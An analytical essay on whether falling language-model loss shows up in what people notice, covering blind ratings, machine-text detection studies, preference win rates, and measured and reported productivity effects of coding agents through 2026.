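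Experience changes what a reader notices. If a model makes a certain absurd mistake once in every 200 samples, someone who reads 20 samples has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while someone who reads 10,000 will see it about 50 times. Such a mistake is surprising at first, as nost described, but readers come to expect it from the model. A newcomer may credit a model with an ability because they haven't yet seen it fail, but a veteran who has seen every kind of failure may be too reluctant to credit it with any ability, and nost admitted to finding this hard.

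### First impressions and the developer's framing

People also tend to anchor on the first model they see, according to notes that nost left for an unwritten part of the essay. Someone who starts with GPT-3 is amazed by its fluent, well-organised text and gives GPT-3 the credit, though GPT-2 could already produce much of it. People who started with GPT-2 had felt a similar amazement a year earlier. The smallest GPT-2 amazed nost far more than any later model did. Anchoring can also make people underrate later progress, because nothing after the first surprise feels as new.

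This is a plausible account of how impressions form, but nost offered no experiment to support it. Experienced users' recollections in the frontpage copy of the Hacker News discussion differ widely. One user had made podcast episodes with GPT-2, which drifted into gibberish, and then with GPT-3, which could follow a story. Both felt like milestones to this user, who gave up soon after GPT-3.5 because the more capable models wrote less creatively. Another thought the biggest leap was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and that OpenAI's o1 was another big one. A third replied that the real leap came with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that o1 was barely better.

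A developer's presentation can bias readers' impressions. OpenAI opens its progress page with "AI has been evolving at an incredible rate" and arranges the answers by year, so readers know which one is supposed to be best before they start. Hiding the model names, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did in a public poll on GPT-4.5, would help.

nost gave an earlier example. Brown and colleagues used the term "meta-learning" for GPT-3's improvement when it saw solved examples. In a footnote, they left open whether the model was learning a new task or recognising one from its training. Many readers nevertheless took the term to mean that GPT-3 had a new kind of intelligence, and nost thought public discussion had accepted OpenAI's framing too readily.

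The way a company presents a model can also make users think less of it. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the feeling that progress had stalled mostly to inflated expectations. OpenAI had hyped the launch and given the model a new whole number, so people expected a leap. They might well have been pleased with the same model if OpenAI had called it GPT-4.6.

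### How nost's prediction turned out

In 2021, nost predicted that larger language models would make existing strengths more reliable and easier to use, without adding fundamentally new ones. The models would be able to automate routine language tasks and would have a large effect on the world, but their abstract reasoning would remain weak compared with their other abilities and would accomplish little.

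nost based part of the argument on the loss itself. Raising the probability of one token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss by as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. Training should therefore favour fixing a model's worst weaknesses first, so that it becomes passable at everything early and then improves gradually. nost knew of only one ability that had appeared suddenly, GPT-3's arithmetic. In the addenda of November 2021, nost acknowledged having written this without knowing about BIG-bench, whose preliminary results had included two tasks on which performance rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters. nost didn't specifically withdraw the prediction.

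nost's prediction about reasoning has held up poorly. According to Epoch AI, the length of tasks that models can complete half the time grew 900-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Models trained to reason have also become far better at competition mathematics. That prediction was about making models larger, however, and much of this progress came from post-training. But GPT-4.5, which OpenAI presented mainly as a larger pretraining run, also made large gains in mathematics.

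It is harder to say whether models gained any fundamentally new strengths. nost treated an ability as already present if a small model occasionally seemed to show it. By that standard, going from one success in a thousand to nine in ten only makes an old strength more reliable, and almost no result could refute the prediction. The 900-fold increase resembles what nost saw in the bot, which kept going for longer before it went wrong. nost was right that models can improve this way without any single upgrade feeling like a new ability, but underestimated how much a model could do once it could keep going for hours.

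## Blind ratings and preference tests

nost and the other long-term users knew which model had written what they were reading. In a blind test the raters don't know, so a model's reputation can't sway them. Some tests ask people to grade a single reply or to guess whether a person wrote it, and others ask which of two replies is better.

### Ratings of a chatbot as its loss fell

The most direct test of whether loss tracks perceived quality came shortly before GPT-3. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) presented Meena, the Google chatbot that Barnett cited in the 2021 dispute. Its best version had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next token in 40 billion words of public social media conversation. The Google team trained versions that differed in number of layers, length of training and network design, then compared their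 perplexities with people's ratings of their replies.

Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense in the conversation and, if it did, whether it was specific to that conversation. If someone says they love tennis, "That's nice" makes sense but would fit many other remarks, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. The score, called SSA, is the average of the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones.

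The question about specificity was necessary. As a check, the team wrote a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real chatbot. But they found none of its replies specific, so its SSA was 35%, while DialoGPT's was 51%.

Each version of Meena replied to 1,477 fixed openings of one to three turns, and five workers judged each reply. Workers also held 100 free conversations with each version, lasting 14 to 28 turns. Perplexity accounted for 94% of the variation between versions in sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) on the fixed openings, and 93% in free conversation. The best version had a perplexity of 10.2 (a loss of 2.32 nats per token) and an SSA of 72% in free conversation, compared with 86% for people talking to each other.

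This is good evidence that people notice the effects of lower loss, but the conditions favoured a close fit between loss and ratings. All the versions learned from the same collection of conversations, and the team measured loss on the kind of text that the raters judged. Most of the fixed openings were small talk about topics such as hobbies, opinions and feelings, with no arithmetic or deeper factual questions. Adiwardana and colleagues said it was unclear whether the nearly straight line would continue at lower perplexities.

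Google also improved the ratings without changing the network. Meena generated 20 candidate replies and sent the one it gave the highest probability, which raised SSA by about 10 points over sending a single sample. Restricting each choice of token to the 40 most likely raised the score in conversation from 72% to 74%. Meena had repeated itself towards the end of about a third of conversations, and a rule that discarded repetitive replies raised the score to 79%. These last two changes closed half the gap between the best version and people, although the loss stayed the same. A user who tried Meena before and after them could easily have thought that Google had trained a better model.

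### Can readers tell that a machine wrote it?

Brown and colleagues gave the eight models they had trained for GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles that weren't in the training data, and had each model write articles of about 200 words. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and said which they thought a machine had written. Guessing would be right half the time. Readers were right 86% of the time on articles from a deliberately bad model, so most were paying attention.

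| Parameters | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

The articles became harder to detect as model size increased and loss fell. Post-training can't be the reason, since none of these models had any. The trend is uneven, because readers detected the 760-million-parameter model's articles more often than those from the model half its size, but there doesn't appear to be a sudden jump at GPT-3.

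Between the two largest models, accuracy fell by only 3 points, and the confidence intervals overlap. When adding two three-digit numbers, the same models scored 8% and 80%. Anyone who judged them only by their short news articles could have concluded they were about equally capable.

Readers did no better with more text. When Brown and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52%. Barnett and Besiroglu's ideal judge would need only about 24 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, given an excess loss of 0.19 nats, the refitted formula's estimate for a model of GPT-3's dimensions. A 500-word article has about 700 tokens, enough for a judge 50 times slower to reach odds of about 14 to 1. The calculation is rough, because excess loss applies to human text and not to the model's own writing, but it suggests that ordinary readers missed nearly all the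 evidence in the articles.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) examined what such readers pay attention to. The study compared the full GPT-2 with GPT-3 on stories, local news and recipes. The prompt for each generated text contained three human-written examples. Each of the 780 raters received almost no instructions and read five texts, some by people and some by one of the two models.

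| Type of text | Accuracy with GPT-2 | Accuracy with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

Raters found GPT-3's text harder to detect than GPT-2's, especially in stories. But they had beaten chance by only 8 points with GPT-2, which is surprising given how different the two models seemed to users. Possible reasons are that the texts were short, the models had examples to follow, and raters may miss contradictions they aren't looking for. Raters did better against earlier models in other studies that Clark and colleagues cite. In one, trained raters detected text from a smaller GPT-2 model 71.4% of the time, though the texts and participants were different.

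The raters' explanations suggest why they did so badly. In a sample of 150 comments on the GPT-3 test, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and only 25% concerned what the text said. GPT-3 rarely makes spelling mistakes, so looking for them helped little. Raters used the same features to reach opposite conclusions, and some had outdated ideas of what a machine could write. One rater took a pirate's wish to be home with his wife and son as a sign of a human author, but GPT-3 had written it. For both models, about half the raters' answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, so they were no less confident when they were only guessing.

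Clark and colleagues trained new groups of raters, which slightly improved their accuracy against GPT-3. Accuracy rose to 52% with written advice, 55% with three practice texts and explanations, and 53% with three pairs of human and machine texts to compare. Only the improvement from practice texts was statistically significant. After practice, half of the reasons raters gave concerned content, twice the earlier share, but their judgments were still unreliable.

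### Why a test at chance level can't rank models

Once readers' accuracy is down to 50%, a better model can't make them any more uncertain. Readers could have scored 50% on GPT-4's text too, even if it wrote better than GPT-3. Small differences just above chance are also hard to measure. A researcher would need about 19,000 independent judgements of each model to tell a true accuracy of 51% from one of 52%, and Clark and colleagues had fewer than 2,000.

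Accuracy can even fall below 50% if readers find the machine's text more convincing than human writing, as happened with individual articles. Only 12% of judgements were correct for the GPT-3 article that readers found hardest to identify, which was about a split in the Methodist church. A later model could also become easier to detect as it improved, because few people write a flawless recipe with a cheerful introduction and a neat list of tips. As models get better, how human a text looks becomes a worse guide to how good it is.

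### Preferences between generations

Asking raters which of two answers is better avoids this limit, because neither answer has to pass for human. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 this way on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to its developer API. Raters saw the two responses in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of prompts. The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points.

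A win rate can be converted into a rating gap on the scale that chess players use, which also appears on many chatbot leaderboards. If one model wins a share p of comparisons, then

rating gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.702, the odds of a win are about 2.36 to 1, and the gap is 149 points. In chess, a player rated 149 points above an opponent would expect to take about 70% of the points from their games. The conversion adds no new information, but it puts different win rates on one scale. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reported win rates over GPT-4o on three classes of queries:

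| Comparison | Win rate | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 70.2% | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, highest class | 63.2% | 94 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, middle class | 57.0% | 49 |
| GPT-4.5 over GPT-4o, lowest class | 56.8% | 48 |

The prompts and raters differed between the two tests, and GPT-4o had a year more development than GPT-4, so the table doesn't show that progress slowed by a half or two thirds. The GPT-4.5 announcement also omits the number of queries and whether the testers knew which model was which.

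A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner's answers were. Suppose GPT-4 was clearly better on 40% of prompts, and the answers to the other 60% were so close that raters effectively chose at random. GPT-4 would win 40% plus half of 60%, or 70%. It would also win 70% if it had a slight edge on every prompt. Users could see an obvious difference on some prompts in the first case, but on none in the second. If ties are split evenly as in the first case, a 57% win rate means a clear difference on only 14% of prompts.

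Many everyday requests are also too easy to show which of two good models is better. If both can write a polite email, comparing a thousand of their polite emails will produce a win rate near 50%, even if one model is much better at harder work. OpenAI reduced this problem by removing very common prompts, such as greetings, from the GPT-4 test, but GPT-3.5 could probably already handle most of what people ask a chatbot.

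### Karpathy's notes and poll

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users in a post that it "won't crush benchmarks" and said it had a magic he hadn't felt before (quoted in the blogger Zvi's *On GPT-4.5*). If the model had improved in ways that benchmarks missed, people comparing its answers with those of earlier models should have been able to see the difference.

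Karpathy used GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes his notes in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*. Karpathy recalled a hackathon two years earlier where people looked for prompts on which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5. They found some, but clear-cut examples were hard to find. He had the same feeling about GPT-4.5, which he said had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute: "Everything is a little bit better and it's awesome", though not in ways that were easy to point to.

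We can compare his memory of GPT-4 with measurements of the improvement over GPT-3.5. Raters preferred GPT-4 on 70% of prompts, and it scored 16 points higher on MMLU. So a model can be much better on difficult tests even when an expert has trouble finding a prompt that shows it. If clear examples were rare, the 70% probably came more from slight advantages on many prompts than from obvious wins on 40% of them and an even split on the rest.

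Karpathy then ran a public poll on X comparing how GPT-4.5 and an older model answered five prompts, which TBPN Digest (2025) describes as humorous. Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* reports that 56% of voters preferred GPT-4.5 on the first question, 43% on the second and 35% on the third. GPT-4.5 also lost the last two, so the older model won four of the five.

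Accounts of the poll disagree about which older model it used. Willison identifies it as GPT-4o, while the other two call it GPT-4. GPT-4o seems more likely, because it was OpenAI's standard chat model at the time and people often called any model in that family GPT-4. If so, the poll didn't compare GPT-4.5 with the GPT-4 released in March 2023, and its result is weak evidence of what a tenfold increase in pretraining achieved.

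Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5's answer in all five cases. TBPN Digest reports that he attributed the disagreement to "high taste", meaning that he could see something most voters missed. He may have been right, since Clark's raters also missed a great deal. But unlike the voters, he knew which answers came from the new model. If taste is the explanation, experienced writers who judge the answers blind should agree with one another and tend to choose GPT-4.5. Without such a test, it is too easy to use people's votes as the evidence of their taste, which makes the explanation circular.

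The poll is also weak evidence against GPT-4.5. Voters were people who happened to see Karpathy's posts and chose to take part. He picked the prompts, and all five asked for much the same kind of writing. The main problem is that five prompts are too few, even with thousands of votes on them. If the two models had an equal chance of winning each prompt, the older one would win at least four out of five 19% of the time. Even if most people would prefer GPT-4.5 on 57% of all such prompts, it would win no more than one of five about 11% of the time. The poll is therefore compatible with OpenAI's figures, though it suggests that GPT-4.5's advantage in humorous writing wasn't obvious.

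### What raters reward besides ability

An example in the GPT-4.5 announcement shows how a preference can depend on tone and format. A user writes that they are having a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 sympathises in a few sentences and asks whether they want to talk or be distracted. The model it is compared with gives a numbered list of six pieces of advice. Many people would prefer the first answer, but either model could surely have written both. OpenAI presents the example as a sign of greater "EQ", though the preference may come more from post-training than from lower loss.

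Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, provide more systematic evidence. They hired professional script writers to write hundreds of conversations on subjects such as choosing a phone or following a recipe. At each turn, a model wrote the next reply based on the conversation so far. Five people then compared it with the writer's own reply, without knowing the source of either. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's reply was reasonable.

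Reasonableness scores were nearly the same for all the models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. In 2020, versions of Meena had still scored differently on a similar question, but by 2026 almost any chatbot could pass it in an everyday conversation. Raters in pilot studies had also struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable.

Content and style ratings did separate the models, but not simply by ability. Subasic and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on some of the script writers' conversations. Its content and style scores were about 40% higher than those of the older models without this training, and comparable to GPT-5's. It had learned to reply more as these writers do, and the ratings measured closeness to a human reply rather than general quality, so the similar scores don't mean it could do everything GPT-5 can. A developer could also gain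 a lot in an ordinary preference test by training a model to reply the way raters like.

Length is part of that manner. In one example from Subasic and colleagues, a customer can't decide which car to buy. The script writer suggests a test drive of a popular truck, while the model's reply lists at least six numbered questions on topics such as passengers, fuel and budget. A rater marked the model's reply as unreasonable. Someone comparing written answers to a technical question might well reward the same thoroughness. Raters may also favour a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one if they don't check the facts, or an answer that agrees with what they already believe. A preference test can't distinguish these reactions from a response to quality unless somebody checks the answers.

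Analysts can partly correct for style. Suppose a model writes the longer answer in 80% of its comparisons. It wins 65% of those and 40% of the ones in which its answer is shorter, for an overall win rate of 60%. If it had written the longer answer only half the time, its expected win rate would be 52.5%, the average of 65% and 40%, and the rating gap would shrink from 70 points to 17. The same method works for headings, lists and other formatting. But it can overcorrect, since an answer may be longer because the model knew more.

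Public leaderboards, where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, collect far more prompts than Karpathy's poll did. They have the same difficulty with style, and because visitors choose what to ask, easy requests can dominate. Developers also have a strong incentive to score well. If a developer entered ten equally good versions of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points in its rating, and publicised only the best result, that result would on average be about 15 points too high. That error would be about a tenth of the 149-point gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but nearly a third of the 48-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

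Replacing the human raters with a language model makes a test cheaper but not more reliable. Subasic and colleagues found that when all five of their raters agreed, a model that gave yes-or-no verdicts matched them 93% of the time. When only two of the five agreed, it matched the most common rating about 76% of the time. The model judge did worse on the cases that people found difficult, and comparisons between two successive generations of a good model are likely to include many such cases.

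### Designing a test that can separate two models

A better test would use about 400 independent prompts, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%. More votes on each prompt make the verdict on that prompt less noisy, but they don't make up for having too few prompts. The researcher should also choose the prompts before seeing any answers, since anyone who tries 50 and posts the five that most favor one model can make either model look better.

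The prompts need to be hard enough that the weaker model often fails. A quick check is to include a model already known to be worse, as Brown and colleagues did with their deliberately bad one. If raters can't tell even that model from the others, a tie between the two models being compared is very weak evidence that they are equally capable. Letting raters declare a tie also helps separate a slight edge on every prompt from a clear advantage on a few.

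Hiding the models' names may not make the test blind, since a regular user can recognise a chatbot by its headings or its closing question. Giving both models the same instructions about length and format reduces this problem and some of the bias towards style. To isolate the effect of loss, the researcher would also have to give both models the same post-training.

Experts with time to read closely should rate technical responses, and as many tasks as possible should have checkable answers. Raters can then say which explanation they prefer, while researchers separately score whether it was correct. If a new model wins on preference but not on correctness, its developer has probably improved its style. Fiction and humour have no single correct answer, but researchers can still measure how much experienced readers agree.

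Clark and colleagues recommend giving raters practice examples and asking them to explain their choices, because the explanations can show that raters are judging something the researcher didn't intend. They would also prefer researchers to move from isolated passages to alternatives such as asking raters whether a model's advice is helpful, or having people write stories with the model's help. Someone who has to use the text has more reason to read it carefully than someone paid to rate five passages.

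## Records of practical use: did usefulness arrive in jumps?

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models in three sizes that OpenAI had post-trained. Raters preferred the replies of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had solved examples in its prompt. The smaller model almost certainly had the higher loss. The scaling formulas put the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter base model roughly 0.3 to 0.6 nats per token above GPT-3's, and the upper figure is as large as the whole difference in loss between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

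The post-training had three steps. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts trained the language model to write answers that the second model scored highly. At full size, raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with solved examples 71% of the time. Raters later preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's on 70% of prompts. The raters and prompts differed, but post-training seems able to increase people's preference for a model's answers about as much as a new generation does.

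The training gives especially clear evidence that loss can fall without a change in usefulness. After reinforcement learning alone, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including HellaSwag and French translation. Ouyang and colleagues then mixed in training steps that lowered the loss on GPT-3's original training text. Most of the drop in test scores disappeared, and raters liked the replies as much as before.

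Public tests also had little in common with what customers wanted. About 46% of their prompts asked the model to write something, while only 6% asked it to classify a text or answer questions about one. But the prompts came mainly from people already using an earlier InstructGPT, who had probably learned to phrase requests as instructions. GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks with more careful prompting, so part of the improvement came from making existing abilities easier to use. InstructGPT also made up information half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, in 21% of answers instead of 41%, so ease of use doesn't explain the whole improvement.

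ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, brought language models to a far wider public than any earlier release. OpenAI has never published the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind it, so outsiders can't check whether text prediction had improved by an unusual amount. GPT-3.5 was much better than GPT-3 at exam questions. ChatGPT also had post-training for conversation and a web page where people could start talking to it. These changes reached the public together, so we can't tell from the surge in use how much each contributed.

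### How steady progress can produce a sudden change in use

Even if models improve steadily, people may suddenly start using them for a job once they are reliable enough to do it. Willison (2026) described the coding models of late 2025 as getting "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

Suppose a programmer needs two hours to do a task by hand. She can instead spend one hour briefing a coding agent (a model that can edit files and run programs on its own) and checking its work, but if the agent fails, she has to do the task herself.

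| Agent's success rate | Expected time with the agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 132 minutes | −12 minutes |
| 50% | 120 minutes | 0 |
| 60% | 108 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 84 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 72 minutes | 48 minutes |

A sensible programmer would never use the agent at 40% and always use it at 60%. Her use jumps at the break-even point, but the time she saves rises gradually from zero, because an agent just past that point saves her almost no time. So this kind of threshold better explains a rush of new users than a sudden gain in output.

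The gain can be large if people also spend less time supervising a more reliable agent. If the programmer whose agent is 90% reliable finds that 15 minutes of briefing and checking is enough, her expected time falls from 72 minutes to 27. Small cuts in the error rate per step compound over long tasks, so a modest improvement in the model might be enough for her to supervise it less.

People also have different break-even points. If these are spread widely, total use will rise smoothly even though each person switches abruptly. Total use will jump only if many people have similar break-even points or try the tool at about the same time, perhaps because of a well-publicised release.

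### What programmers reported in late 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) describes a weekend with a preview version, which did most of the work on a revision of one of Willison's programs that changed 39 files and added about 2,000 lines. When the preview expired on Sunday evening, he went back to the older Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace. He thought the new model was excellent, but he wasn't confident that his work had shown a meaningful difference between the two.

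Within weeks he was calling the period an inflection point. Willison, in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, gathered similar accounts from other people:

- On 30 January 2026 he posted remarks by Chris Ashworth, who makes theatre software and had thought AI tools were garbage each time he checked over two years. Ashworth had just built a lighting design program in a few days, for an audience of three people.
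- On 18 February he quoted the writer Paul Ford, who said of the coding agent Claude Code that "in November it suddenly got much better". Ford had been finishing side projects that had sat untouched for a decade.
- On 27 February he quoted Max Woolf, a sceptic about coding agents, who called Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released just months earlier.
- On 13 March he pointed to the public record of code contributions by Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, which are sparse until November and much denser from December to February.

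Karpathy was the most emphatic. In a note that Willison (2026) reposted on 26 February, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", and that the change was not gradual. According to The Decoder, he had been sceptical of agents as recently as October.

The reports are hard to dismiss because there are many of them and several come from former sceptics. But Willison was collecting posts about an inflection, so his collection would not include people who noticed nothing. Ashworth tried these tools only now and then, so he also saw months of progress at once, like people who had seen only GPT-2 and GPT-3. Willison made the only direct switch between two models and noticed no difference. That fits the threshold account if both models were already good enough for his project, but then the threshold must be different for harder work.

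The accounts also differ about the cause. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, mainly credits Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code, the program the model uses to edit files and run commands. Willison named both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and dated them to November, although GPT-5.2 came out in December. Anthropic didn't publish a loss for Opus 4.5, so nobody outside the company can say whether better text prediction contributed much.

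### Measured trends over the same months

The best statistical evidence for a sudden change comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and counted their commits, which are saved sets of changes. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, to avoid mistaking seasonal changes, such as a Christmas lull, for effects of the tool.

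For people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the tool's effect on commits declined, held steady through two Opus models, and then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later gains came more from better models than from practice. They point out that early users of GitHub's Copilot autocomplete in 2022 showed no such rise, and that Copilot's underlying model didn't change during the study.

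This matches the programmers' accounts, but the data end on 22 December 2025, so the rise covers only about four weeks. Some developers may also have used the new version of Opus more because it was cheaper. Willison noted that the price had fallen from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens.

Data from one software company show how hard it is to credit a particular model release with a rise in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's pull requests, which are batches of changes that developers submit for review. The share that the company labelled as AI-written rose from near zero to about 90%, most steeply after Opus 4.5. But when the paper tested for an effect on output at each model's release date, a made-up release in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.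 AI use was rising so fast that almost any date would have looked important.

Broader measures mostly show an acceleration that began before November. Demirer and colleagues found that the numbers of merged pull requests and new projects on public GitHub rose above their earlier trends around early 2025. The number of new iPhone apps, previously 30,000 to 50,000 a month, rose sharply during 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests to OpenAI's Codex project from April 2025 to June 2026, using AI models to estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In a small but growing share of cases, one contributor's work from a single day would have taken more than 24 hours by this estimate. METR's time horizons were also lengthening well before November.

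Something probably changed for heavy users of coding agents around the end of 2025, when progress was already accelerating. There is much too little evidence to say that the models' underlying ability jumped.

### When researchers time the work

People can be wrong about whether a tool helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial of AI coding tools, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers usually used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

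The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

That is a strong reason to distrust people's reports that AI made them faster, including those from late 2025. It counts less against Ashworth, whose evidence was a finished program he would otherwise never have written. The trial also covered only experts working on code they knew well. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 trial at Google in which 96 engineers did the same complex task. AI made them an estimated 21% faster, with wide uncertainty. METR (2025) worried that readers would take its trial to mean AI tools weren't capable or useful, when its other research had found models completing tasks that take people one to two hours. A model that can complete such tasks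 can still slow down developers who know their project well.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Negative numbers mean AI saved time.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

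The estimate for the returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup, but both results in the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two.

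For example, suppose AI halves the time on half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of only about 17%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have driven away more people. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble recording their time. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate but says the data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

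In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work. Their median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Two estimates a year apart can't show whether the increase was sudden.

### A company that set out to double its output

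In June 2025, the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. It set no limit on their spending on AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

Output hardly changed when the company announced the target. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then climbed to 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and twice its earlier level after nine. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. This looks much more like a gradual increase than a threshold, even though individual developers decided abruptly to adopt AI.

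The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the official target for pull requests. It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Adjusting for whatever affected the whole company each month lowers the estimate to 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods miss gains that grow with use.

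The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 and only 12% in older ones, where it wasn't statistically significant. That may help explain why METR's experts got so little from AI in their mature projects. Each reviewer also had to deal with about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that is a crude measure of quality.

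### From code written to software used

Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of AI shrinks at each stage between writing code and releasing software. These are the increases 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopts a tool:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
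| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Software releases | 10% | 20% |

For all the kinds of tool combined, including agents that work unattended, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Releases probably rose less because people still have to review, test and package the code. If a team can review only 12 changes a week, an agent that raises the number written from 10 to 30 adds two finished changes a week. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so 0.25 means that more code is a poor substitute for more reviewing.

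The percentages probably overstate the effect on total output, because each developer counts equally and the least active gained most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter and by 62% among the most active. Some of the increase may also come from people adopting a tool just as they begin a busy project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two coding tools without AI. One had no lasting effect. The other, which may itself help programmers, raised commits by 23%, far less than the agents did.

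The extra software has few users so far. Total use of new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in the iPhone, Android and Chrome stores, even as the number of apps grew. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have limited attention for them.

A threshold can make the use of a model change suddenly even when the model improves steadily. Bottlenecks can have the opposite effect, so that finished work changes slowly even when the model improves suddenly. Whether use or finished work changed suddenly or gradually is therefore poor evidence of how the model's ability changed, and even poorer evidence of how its loss changed.

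### User counts and revenue

Adoption figures can also rise much faster than output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 160,000 developers, estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this has increased code contributions by 3.6%. By early 2026, about a year after its release, Claude Code alone accounted for more than 5% of commits to public GitHub projects. This is probably an undercount, because many people submit its work under their own names.

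Numbers like these can grow steeply without any change in the model. If every user persuades one more person to sign up each month, the number of users doubles monthly until few are left to persuade. Employers can speed this up by telling staff to use AI, as the company in the study by He and colleagues did. A jump in sign-ups after a release is more informative, but a release usually brings publicity and new features as well as a new model.

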